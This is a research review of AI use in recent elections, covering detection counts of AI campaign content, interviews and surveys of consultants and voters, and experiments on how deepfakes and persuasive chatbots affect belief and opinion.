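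The researchers checked text with Pangram, a commercial program that labels a passage as AI, human or mixed, and counted both "AI" and "mixed" as detected. For images, they asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model, whether each picture was AI-generated. They deliberately chose tools that a regulator or journalist could also buy.

| Source | Text flagged as AI | Images flagged as AI |
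|---|---|---|
| Campaign websites | 7.5% of 12,206 samples | 10.5% of 464 |
| X | 8.2% of 15,714 samples | 6.1% of 104,098 |
| Email | 3.7% of 2,076 samples | Not examined |
| All sources | 7.6% of 29,996 samples | 6.1% of 104,562 |

The text figure is the more reliable of the two. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite independent evaluations in which Pangram seldom mistook human writing for AI. Pangram needs a reasonable amount of text, so they excluded anything under 70 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This removed most of the short posts that fill a typical X account, and the remaining posts averaged only 125 tokens, so the X results are less certain than the website results. Pangram may also miss text that a person drafted and a chatbot polished.

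The image figure has a more serious problem. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 pictures from an earlier study of X posts about the 2024 election, half of them AI-generated. The model agreed with the earlier labels on 78.3% of the pictures, missed an AI image in 16.5% of cases and wrongly flagged an ordinary one in 5.2%. Those numbers add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all 340 pictures. The model therefore wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 ordinary pictures, or roughly one in ten.

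The detector flagged 6.1% of the candidates' images. In the test, it wrongly flagged one ordinary picture in ten, and at that rate it would have flagged more than 6.1% even if no campaign had used AI. Its false-alarm rate must therefore be lower on campaign photos, but nobody knows how much lower. If it made no false alarms and caught two-thirds of AI images, as it did in the test, then about 9% of candidates' images were AI-generated. If its false-alarm rate was only somewhat lower than in the test, the true share could be close to zero. The earlier study's labels add to the uncertainty because they came from an OpenAI model and contained some errors. It is safe to conclude that AI images were a small minority of what candidates posted, but the 6.1% figure is not a reliable estimate of their share.

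The same problem affects the finding on disclosure. The researchers took a random sample of 505 X posts with flagged images and looked for any disclosure, by the candidate or by X, that the image was AI-generated. They found none. If all 505 images were AI-generated, this would mean campaigns disclose fewer than 1% of such images. But some were probably ordinary photographs, with nothing to disclose. The conclusion that disclosure is rare still holds, because if campaigns labeled even a modest share of their AI-generated images, some labels would have shown up in hundreds of posts. On the websites, the researchers found only one statement that the site contained AI content, and it did not specify which content.

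Gueorguieva and colleagues also measured how use changed over time by giving each campaign a score from 0 to 1. The score combines the detector's scores for the campaign's text, weighted by length, with the share of its images that the model flagged. Scores for US House and state legislative candidates in both chambers rose significantly from 2024 to 2025, after no significant change the year before. Scores for mayors rose a year earlier.

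The 2025 rise is weaker evidence of growing use than it seems, because the two years had different elections. In 2024, 44 states held regular legislative elections. In 2025, only two did, though there were also 95 special legislative elections, and the only US House races were special elections. Some of the rise could therefore reflect where elections were held. Use probably still grew, because the tools became much better and cheaper.

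### Which candidates use it

The clearest difference was between challengers and incumbents, whose scores were 0.014 lower on average, or about 20% in relative terms. Money doesn't seem to be the main reason, because better-funded campaigns used slightly more AI, and this effect did not differ significantly between incumbents and challengers. Incumbents may need AI less because they already have staff, photographs and years of written material, while a first-time challenger has to produce everything at once, but the study did not test this.

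Republicans' scores were only about 5% higher than Democrats', whereas in Wesleyan's count Republicans bought about seven times as many AI ads as Democrats. The two counts cover different years and different material, and Gueorguieva and colleagues did not analyze video. The simplest explanation for the difference is that both parties use AI for everyday writing and pictures, while the conspicuous video ads of 2026 were mostly a Republican tactic. If so, restrictions on realistic video and restrictions on text would affect the two parties differently.

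Campaigns in the United States must report their expenses, and the researchers matched 129 candidates to payments for AI tools in federal records and those of four states. The most common recipients were Prompt.io (18 candidates), Calltime AI (17), Grammarly (16), Otter AI (15) and OpenAI (14). Most of these companies help with outreach or logistics. Only four candidates had paid for tools that can generate images or similar media, which the researchers took to include Descript, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and Canva.

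Four is far too few to explain the flagged images, even if the detector was often wrong. A campaign that uses a free tool has nothing to report, and one that hires a consultant reports only the consultant's fee. A reported payment for AI also doesn't show that a campaign published AI content. The detectors found none from about half of the 129 candidates who had paid for AI. Those candidates may have bought software to transcribe meetings or manage phone calls.

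### States with and without AI election laws

By the end of 2025, 26 states had passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require its disclosure. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether candidates under such laws used less AI.

In a simple comparison, candidates in states with a disclosure law had scores about 6% higher than otherwise similar candidates in states with no law, and those in states with a ban had scores about 15% higher. The laws are unlikely to have caused this. Legislators may have acted where campaigns were already using AI, or the states may differ in some other way that the model did not capture.

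The researchers therefore ran a second test to remove fixed differences between states. It compared a state's candidates before its law took effect with those running afterwards, and used the change in other states over the same period to estimate what would have happened without the law. It also adjusted for party, incumbency, funding, special elections and the partisan lean of the district.

| Office | Estimated difference under a law | 95% confidence interval |
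|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal (144 candidates) | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The estimates are in transformed units, so their signs and ranges are more informative than their sizes. The interval for all offices combined includes zero, so the data are consistent with a modest fall, no change or a small rise. The interval lies entirely below zero only for federal candidates.

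The estimate for state legislative candidates is nearly as large as the one for congressional candidates but less precise, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The results therefore don't show that the laws work on candidates for Congress but not on candidates for state legislatures. When researchers test several groups, one may also reach statistical significance by chance. The researchers caution that these differences are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behavior.

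A more basic reason to expect little effect is that most of the laws target "materially deceptive" content, and a chatbot-drafted policy page is not deceptive in that sense. So a law could stop every malicious deepfake in a state and barely change the average candidate's score. The study is good evidence that the laws have not discouraged candidates from using AI in general, but very little evidence about whether they deter the fakes that legislators were worried about.

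### Canada and Ireland

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images that users shared on X, Bluesky and Reddit from April 24 to 29, 2025, around the federal vote on April 28. They excluded reposts on X and X accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

The researchers trained their own detector on more than five million real and synthetic images, then tested it on 1,220 hand-checked pictures from the same social media data. It correctly identified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the synthetic ones. This is a much better basis for a count than the American study had, because the test used the same kind of pictures as the study and the detector rarely mistook real images for synthetic ones.

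The detector flagged 5.9% of the images. Correcting for false positives and false negatives raises the estimate to about 6.6%. The rate was highest on X, at 7.9%, followed by Reddit at 3.3% and Bluesky at 2.2%.

Livernoche and colleagues use "deepfake" for any AI-generated picture, and most of these images would not qualify under the usual definition. They used a second AI model to sort the flagged images by apparent purpose. About half were non-political or harmless political content such as memes and satire, and many of the non-political ones were altered logos or overlays. The rest included attacks on politicians, conspiracy theories, propaganda, hate and fabricated scenes that resembled news photographs.

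On X, AI images of all kinds drew 0.5% of views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. If the shares of views and of images cover the same posts, the average AI image got about one-seventeenth as many views as the average ordinary image. The accounts that posted the most AI images tended to have small followings, so their ordinary posts may have drawn just as few views, and the gap does not show that people ignore AI images. Fabricated scenes were less common, but drew more views than most other kinds of political AI image.

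AI images made up 9.2% of the images posted by accounts the researchers classed as right-leaning, compared with 3.9% for left-leaning accounts. Part of this gap arises because left-leaning accounts posted mostly on Bluesky, where AI images were rare among all accounts, while right-leaning accounts posted mostly on X. The gap was smaller on X alone, at 9.7% compared with 6.5%, and there was essentially no gap on Bluesky.

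The study covers one week and three platforms, and it excludes video, audio, Facebook, TikTok and private messages. It would therefore have missed something like Ireland's fake RTÉ bulletin about Catherine Connolly, which was a video posted on Facebook. Even a count that included the bulletin would have recorded it as one item among thousands, although it falsely reported that she had quit and could have changed the vote of anyone who believed it. The Canadian researchers, working from their own data, were similarly less worried about a large number of AI images than about a few credible fabrications at a tense moment.

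Counts of AI content are therefore a poor guide to risk, since a country with very little of it could still suffer a serious incident and a country with a lot could suffer none.

### Which tools campaigns used, and whether it mattered

The counts don't show which tool made the content, which is the most important missing information for assessing developers' restrictions. Detectors usually can't identify the tool. The Canadian detector was trained on output from both hosted models, such as OpenAI's DALL·E, and open-weight models, such as Stable Diffusion XL, but it only classifies images as synthetic or not. Wesleyan records whether an ad has a disclaimer, but disclaimers like the one on the Talarico video don't name the tool.

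The tool used to make an image can occasionally be identified. On June 9, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott posted a picture of what appeared to be a female version of Talarico. Tuquero reported that Google's Gemini chatbot found that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it. Such a check can work when the file carries a provenance mark, but it does not establish whether the user broke a rule, since obvious mockery may not be misleading.

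In expense reports, candidates listed purchases from Midjourney and ElevenLabs, which both ban campaign work. This suggests that the bans did not deter every campaign. But a receipt does not show what the customer made, and the ElevenLabs purchase could have come before the company's 2024 ban.

As a result, nobody can say what share of the AI content in these elections came from hosted tools and what share from models on private computers. Researchers also can't count the content that restrictions prevented, because it was never made.

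The counts also don't measure the effect on votes. Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico won his race although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Connolly won too. Republicans, who paid for most of the AI ads in the United States, lost heavily in November. These results don't establish that the ads had no effect. In the Texas race, sponsors spent $96 million on advertising in the two weeks before October 11, 73% of it against Talarico or for Paxton, and as far as anyone knows, most of those ads had nothing to do with AI. Without the deepfakes, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if they had angered his supporters into voting. Researchers would have to compare people who saw an ad with similar people who did not to measure its effect.

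## What campaign staff and voters say about AI in campaigns

In India and the United States, people who make political content have told researchers that they avoid deceptive deepfakes mainly because they fear prosecution, a ruined reputation or angry voters. This account fits the 2024 elections fairly well but the 2026 midterms less well, because candidates and party committees ran AI attack ads under their own names in the midterms, even though nearly all voters tell pollsters that faking an opponent's words is unacceptable.

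### Interviews in Taiwan and India

The most detailed interviews are in *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2024 national elections in Taiwan and India. The researchers spoke with 72 people in 55 interviews. The 35 participants in Taiwan were all "defenders," such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and the researchers met them in the weeks around the January 13 vote. In India, the fieldwork began on June 3, two days after voting ended, and the 37 participants also included "creators," such as influencers, political consultants and founders of AI startups.

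Defenders in both places had expected many fake videos of candidates but saw relatively few. They saw many other uses of AI, which the researchers sorted by whether the AI was obvious or hidden and whether the content promoted or attacked the person shown.

| | AI is obvious | AI is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes the person | "Soft fake": Prime Minister Narendra Modi as a dancing rapper | "Auth fake": a candidate's own speech, dubbed into another language with their approval |
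| Attacks the person | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deep fake": a speech altered to include a controversial statement |

Daepp and colleagues use "deepfake" only for hidden attacks, a narrower definition than usual. By their definition, the video of James Talarico in a dress singing about gender is a "deep roast", while the ad that attributed an invented line about farms to Jon Ossoff is a deepfake.

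The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and they could do so without deceiving anyone. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had made one image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was artificial. He said the people who understood the message did not care whether the picture was real.

Creators also had legal and reputational reasons to avoid deception. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI startup, stopped making synthetic videos after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal. He later signed an ethics pledge and decided to put a visible watermark on his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who owns a social media marketing firm, said his industry was so small that he would lose work if people caught him doing "something shady."

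The researchers also found that, to deceive people, a fake has to fit what they already know. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was fake because a real endorsement would have made news around the world. Deceptive fakes therefore appeared mostly when the facts were hard to check, such as during border skirmishes and the media blackout before a vote.

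Daepp and colleagues argue that law, reputation and social context mattered more in explaining the shortage of political deepfakes than the cost and quality of the tools, which earlier researchers had emphasized. Their best evidence is that sexual deepfakes and scam ads, made with the same technology, spread widely in both places. Scammers are already breaking the law and have no reputation to protect, so faking a celebrity adds little to their risk.

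The interviews are weaker evidence. The researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so their findings about creators' motives come only from India. People who make illegal fakes are also unlikely to volunteer for an interview, and those who do have good reason to describe themselves as careful.

These restraints also depend on having something to lose. Anonymous troll groups can abandon an account, and foreign operators don't have to fear local courts. Such groups also use AI to reword one message hundreds of times so that it looks like the opinion of many people. An Indian influencer said that varied captions kept fact-checkers from noticing that a trending hashtag was sponsored.

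Developers' restrictions had a modest effect. Technologists in India told the researchers they avoided them by running open-weight models on their own machines. Casual users seem to have had less freedom. AI images that circulated during a later border conflict showed blood only in cartoon form, which fits image generators' limits on violence. Indian fact-checkers noticed that people made fewer voice clones with ElevenLabs once it charged $1 a month. They attributed the drop to payment tying each clone to a named person, which may have made users afraid of getting caught. The fee is not a reliable deterrent, though, since the magician who cloned Joe Biden's voice also paid $1.

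### American campaigns' fear of a backlash

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, found a similar restraint in American campaigns. Its report *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) draws on 20 interviews with consultants from both parties, AI vendors and others, half before the November 2024 election and half after. Tim Harper said the main limit on harmful uses that year was "self-imposed," because campaign staff believed voters would punish a candidate who made deepfakes. He added that this belief was already "crumbling," according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). He cited AI videos that the White House and Donald Trump had posted to mock protesters and opponents, which some people condemned but others did not.

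A belief like this can restrain campaigns even if it is false, but only until someone tests it and suffers no consequences. In 2025, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted a deepfake attack on Zohran Mamdani and then deleted it, which suggests it still feared the reaction. In 2026, spending on AI ads soared, and Senate Republicans put their own name on the Talarico video.

This growth partly fits what Daepp and colleagues found. Many of the American ads are deep roasts, which they expected to spread. But the Ossoff ad was a hidden attack by a candidate's own campaign, the kind of sponsor they found most cautious. The legal risk was also different. Taiwan can imprison people for distributing deepfakes of candidates, and Indian creators worried about arrest and defamation charges. Many American state laws require only a label, and 19 states had no rules on AI in political content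 as of October 2026.

The effect of timing is harder to separate from that of technology. AI video became much better and cheaper between 2024 and 2026, so the growth could also support the older explanation based on cost and quality. Cheap tools may explain why the ads became possible, but they do not explain why Republicans bought far more of them than Democrats, since both American parties could buy the same tools at the same prices. Larry Huynh, a Democratic strategist, told Axios that he did not see "the same level of skepticism on the Republican side." The restraint seems to depend on the country, the year, and what a campaign's own side will tolerate.

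Campaign professionals still worried about voter backlash to AI in May 2026, but the share who said so depended heavily on the question. In a survey of 68 of them by the newsletter Anchor Change, 27% picked voter backlash when asked to name their top concerns about AI. When asked directly how worried they were that voters would react badly, 60% said very or somewhat. Most saw a backlash as a risk but had bigger worries, above all that the tools would get facts wrong.

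Developers' policies and campaigns' own norms probably both contributed to the restraint of 2024, but the interviews cannot show how much each did. A CDT newsletter (2025) credits companies' policies with helping to prevent harmful uses, while Harper gave more weight to campaigns' norms. A single developer's ban also has limits. OpenAI suspended chatbots imitating the presidential candidates Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., but Kennedy's returned after his campaign switched to another company's model.

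### Which tools consultants use

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed 213 of its members online from March 7 to 15, 2026. In AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 57% said they used AI for work at least daily, up from 34% a year earlier. They valued it mostly for internal work such as drafting proposals and summarizing research. Fewer than one in five listed making creative content, such as videos and graphics, among its most valuable uses. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that 53% of the 68 people in the Anchor Change survey said they used AI to generate creative content for ads. The two results are compatible because a consultant can use AI to make ads without considering that one of its most valuable uses.

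The surveys conflict more seriously on which tools each party prefers.

| Tool | Democrats, AAPC | Republicans, AAPC | Democrats, Anchor Change | Republicans, Anchor Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77% | 67% | 43% | 74% |
| Claude | 45% | 34% | 82% | 58% |

Claude use among AAPC members rose from 10% in 2025 to 42% in 2026, but two months of that growth probably doesn't explain why the party gap on ChatGPT reversed between the two surveys. More likely, the surveys reached different people. Anchor Change's sample is tiny, and neither survey randomly sampled everyone who works on campaigns. In both surveys, Grok was mostly a Republican tool.

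Nobody in these surveys reported whether a developer's rules had changed their work, and the AAPC's published list of obstacles does not include refusals or account bans. Indirect evidence suggests the rules had little effect on everyday writing. At least a fifth of AAPC members named writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals as one of AI's most valuable uses, and ChatGPT was the most popular tool, although OpenAI forbids using it to produce campaign emails at scale. Some of these consultants may have used another company's model, or only polished a draft in ChatGPT. *Self-Regulation Won't Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* (Woolley and Trauthig, July 2024) concluded from interviews with digital marketers that AI was a core campaign tool whose use was "ungoverned."

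Campaign organizations also set their own rules. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini. An official told Axios that Gemini is allowed because it works well with the committee's existing software, a reason unrelated to developers' restrictions. A third of respondents to the Anchor Change survey said they had no AI policy.

The AAPC also asked about a case much like the Talarico video, in which an ad uses a realistic AI recording of a candidate reading aloud a quote they had given to a print publication but never spoken on tape. If the ad disclosed the AI, 48% of consultants called it ethical and 40% unethical. Without disclosure, only 14% called it ethical. Senate Republicans released the Talarico video while the survey was under way, but the AAPC had already asked the same question in 2025. Among consultants who use AI daily, 55%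 called the disclosed version ethical, compared with 38% of those who do not. Using AI may make consultants more comfortable with such ads, or consultants who are already comfortable with them may use AI more.

### What voters say

Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,591 American adults from March 2 to 4 and found that 85% thought it likely or very likely that AI-made political content would spread misleading information about the elections. More than eight in ten agreed regardless of party. But a single false post would make this prediction true. When Marist asked for the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, only 26% chose misleading information, down from 35% in January 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

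Voters also have little trust in campaign messages made by people. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that 53% of adults thought the Republican Party's campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts, and 47% said the same of the Democratic Party's. AP-NORC interviewed 1,036 adults from July 29 to August 10, with a margin of error of 4.1 points.

*Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a poll of 1,568 likely voters on particular uses of AI, conducted for the AAPC's foundation.

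| Use by a campaign | Unacceptable | Unacceptable even if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
| Synthetic voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Writing fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure made almost no difference to voters, but it more than tripled the share of consultants who approved of the recreated quote. The comparison is imperfect because the consultants judged real words and the voters judged invented ones. Still, a consultant who believes that a label makes a fake of an opponent acceptable badly misjudges public opinion. Voters also objected to a clone of the campaign's own candidate, although such clones were a routine product in India.

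*AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), published on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, predicted that years of deepfaked memes from the White House would leave voters desensitized by 2026. Polling shows little sign of that, with 95% of voters still objecting to fake videos of opponents.

For *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), Verasight polled 1,000 people from May 13 to 18 and asked whether campaigns should have to disclose using AI to "write, edit, or generate campaign messages." About 74% answered "Yes, always." Taken literally, this would require campaigns to label a speech that a chatbot had checked for typos, which some respondents may not have intended.

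In a national survey by Catawba College and YouGov in September 2026, 85% favored labels, and the same share favored making it illegal to distribute AI content that falsely shows a candidate or election official saying or doing something. *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* (Bitzer, 2026) reports that 36% ranked the federal government first when asked who should be responsible for the rules, while 18% chose the companies that develop AI tools. Only 4% of the consultants in the AAPC wanted technology companies to take the lead.

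### Why campaigns still run these ads

By their own account, campaigns disclose their use of AI far less often than voters want. Only 12% of the professionals in the Anchor Change survey who used AI in material for voters said they always disclosed it. The true share may be lower, since researchers found no disclosures in their sample of candidates' posts.

In October 2026, the House Republicans' campaign arm paid for an ad that appears to use AI to show Jamie Ager, a North Carolina Democrat, hosting a "drag queen barn dance." It had no AI disclaimer, and the state did not require one. The ad drew on an article about a costume festival that Ager's farm had hosted in 2019. Polls about an unnamed "opponent" do not measure how voters react to an ad like this. Voters who tell a pollster that faking an opponent is wrong may still see it as a fair joke about something real, especially if the target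 belongs to the other party.

FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) speculates that campaigns make AI ads to excite online supporters, who share them, follow the candidate and donate. It cites Spencer Pratt, a California candidate who became widely known partly through AI videos, many made by fans. If so, a campaign could find such videos worthwhile even if it knows most voters dislike them. Nobody has published the fundraising figures needed to test this.

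Polls are a poor measure of whether AI ads deceive voters. The Scripps News poll reported in *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) could count as fooled only people who later learned or suspected that an ad had fooled them. Anyone who still believed a fake would have answered no, and some who answered yes may have mistaken a real ad for an AI one.

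## Experiments on whether AI content deceives or persuades voters

Randomized experiments can detect deceived people whom polls miss, because the researchers know what is false and randomly assign who sees it. In the best-known experiment on political deepfakes, about four in ten Americans believed an invented scandal, but just as many believed it when they read it as text. Chatbots that argue with voters have shown large effects on opinion, but nearly all the evidence comes from paid participants in online surveys.

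The experiments measure whether viewers believe that a fabricated event happened, whether they come to think worse of a candidate, and whether they stop trusting genuine recordings. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. For example, someone who knows that the video of James Talarico singing in a dress is fake may still like him less after watching it.

### Believing a false event

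For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes with help from industry partners and a professional actor. They ran their experiments in fall 2020 on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, published by Lucas's university, WashU. Participants scrolled through a mock Facebook news feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others had an ordinary attack ad or no extra item.

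The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the made-up text headline 42%. These differences are not statistically significant.

That result is based on outdated technology. When Nieman Lab covered an early version of the paper, it noted that truly convincing deepfakes were still relatively difficult to produce. One likely weakness of the older fakes is the voice. In five experiments with 2,215 participants, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* found that people had more trouble spotting a fabricated speech when state-of-the-art speech software produced the audio than when a voice actor recorded it. An experiment that used a voice actor may therefore understate how well a current voice clone deceives.

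In the same five experiments, however, people told real speeches from fabricated ones more accurately when they could see and hear the speaker than when they had only a transcript, because they judged mostly by how the person spoke. This advantage of video depends on flaws in the imitation, so it should shrink as those flaws disappear.

Experiments with newer or cheaper fakes have so far had similar results. Gillian Murphy and colleagues tested deepfakes that an amateur could make at home, and PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that these deceived people but may have done so no better than plain text. Researchers at Utah Valley University showed several deepfake videos they had made to 632 Americans who had been asked how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that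 the deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media. Opinion on a fictional initiative is especially easy to sway because nobody can have a settled view of it, but the comparison with real media suggests that a campaign loses little persuasive power by using a synthetic speaker.

Still images may be harder to judge than video. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, cite research in which people did little better than chance at telling the best AI images from photographs. They tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans, ranging from a written list of common errors to a game. The lessons improved participants' ability to spot fakes by up to 13 percentage points without making them more suspicious of real pictures. Lessons that teach people to look for visual errors will presumably become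 less useful as image generators stop making those errors.

A fake's plausibility seems to matter as much as its appearance. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same participants to judge whether eight news videos were real or fake. Only 21% recognized a short deepfake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognized one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election. The clips also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility. But it fits the finding from the interviews in Taiwan and India that a fake has to match what people already know to deceive them. It also suggests that the Republican ad in which Talarico recites his own old posts was more likely to deceive viewers than a less plausible fake would have been.

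### Thinking worse of the person shown

The deepfake video of Elizabeth Warren made people feel more negatively about her. Its effect was slightly larger than that of the fake audio and text, but the difference was not statistically significant. The video also did not hurt her significantly more than the ordinary attack ad did.

In an experiment with 2,085 participants, reported in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. This conflicts with Barari and colleagues' results on whether video has more effect than text. One possible reason is that Dan tested several kinds of scandal and Barari and colleagues tested one. Another is that Warren was a nationally known politician in the middle of a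 primary, and one more story is unlikely to do much to a reputation that voters have already settled on. If the second explanation is right, the danger is greatest for little-known candidates, whom likeness blocks also protect least.

A fake can hurt its target without deceiving anyone. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands that surveyed people in three waves. The deepfakes had small visual glitches and used voice actors, so an attentive viewer could tell something was wrong, yet they still damaged the politicians shown. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler similarly object to the common practice of measuring deception by asking whether a video seems credible, because that question misses false beliefs and changes of attitude that the video can cause.

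OpenAI's likeness rule and Anthropic's exception for disclosed parody both address the risk that voters will believe a fabricated event happened. If fakes that are disclosed as fake also lower a candidate's standing, these rules don't cover all of the harm. Cruel newspaper cartoons can also lower a candidate's standing, though, and few people would want a company to forbid them.

### Distrusting genuine recordings

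People in Barari and colleagues' second experiment often mistook real clips for fakes, especially when a clip embarrassed their own party. In one, Barack Obama, unaware that his microphone was live, hinted to Russia's president at a deal after the election. Half of Republicans judged the footage authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. People were more likely to believe a real clip when it flattered their own party. When shown a real video of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, 81% of Republicans judged it authentic, compared with 58% of Democrats. Even the most politically knowledgeable participants classified only about five of the eight videos correctly, while random guessing would average four.

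A fake can also create doubt without convincing people. In an early experiment, researchers showed some of their 2,005 participants a well-known deepfake of Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, without the ending that reveals it is fake. The video misled few people, but it left many unsure whether it was real, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The evidence that uncertainty reduced trust is weaker than the rest, because the researchers could randomly assign the video but not the uncertainty.

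A politician can exploit such doubt by dismissing a genuine recording or a true report as fake, and the benefit gained is called the liar's dividend. Researchers tested it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real, embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, all out of office and not running. Most read about the remark, and in two experiments some watched it on video. The politician then either gave no response or dismissed the story as misinformation in a statement written by the researchers. One version of the statement stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

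Both versions of the dismissal increased support for the politician when the story was a written report. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a dismissal. Support rose among the politician's own side, independents and even the other party's voters.

The researchers found that claiming a video was a deepfake helped the politician in only one of four comparisons, in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents. That gain was about two-thirds as large as the one the same statement produced against a written report. The liar's dividend is therefore best established for text, where the excuse is plausible even without deepfakes.

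It is also unclear whether calling a story misinformation helps a politician more than simply denying it. In one experiment, a politician who called a story misinformation kept more support than one who apologized, but not significantly more than one who simply denied it. In another, a fact-check eliminated the small gain from this excuse. Across the experiments, falsely dismissing a story once generally had no effect on trust in the media.

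These findings may not hold in 2026. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in November 2022, and fake videos of candidates have since become ordinary campaign material. A voter who has seen many of them has more reason to believe a politician who calls a real video fake. The experiments' timing also favored the politician, because the denial came right after the scandal, before reporters could respond.

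### Persuasion by chatbot

All of these fakes are one-way messages, but a chatbot can find out why someone disagrees and answer the objection. The largest study of how well this works is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025).

Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the average setup, the difference was 9.4 points.

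They varied the model, its instructions and its training to find out what made the difference.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
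| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to individual voters had a surprisingly small effect, given that much of the worry about AI in campaigns concerns such messages. The researchers gave the model a participant's own explanation of their views, and in some versions their age, gender and party, but no method increased persuasion by more than a point. On this evidence, the individual tailoring that OpenAI's rules forbid adds little to an argument. It could still help a campaign in ways the experiment did not test, such as deciding whom to contact or which issue to raise.

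The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion, and the models were most persuasive when they made as many such claims as they could. Telling them to reframe the issue in moral terms, a technique psychologists have studied for years, worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive.

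The extra claims were less reliable. Across all conversations, a fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The average conversation had between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one false claim. In the most persuasive setups the researchers could identify, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, or about six or seven false claims.

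However, inaccuracy does not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped persuade people after accounting for the total number of claims. The errors seem to result from pushing a model to produce more facts than it has. An honest campaign could therefore unintentionally spread a lot of false information.

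The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger hosted model. Training the small model to imitate successful conversations did not produce a significant gain.

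Two details qualify this. The small model matched an older GPT-4o, and the version from March 2025 was still ahead at nearly 12 points. More importantly, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. The experiment shows that a small model can write highly persuasive replies, but a hosted model was choosing among them. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI altogether would have to train an open-weight model to do the choosing, which seems feasible but was not part of the test. (A later section considers what this means for developers' restrictions.)

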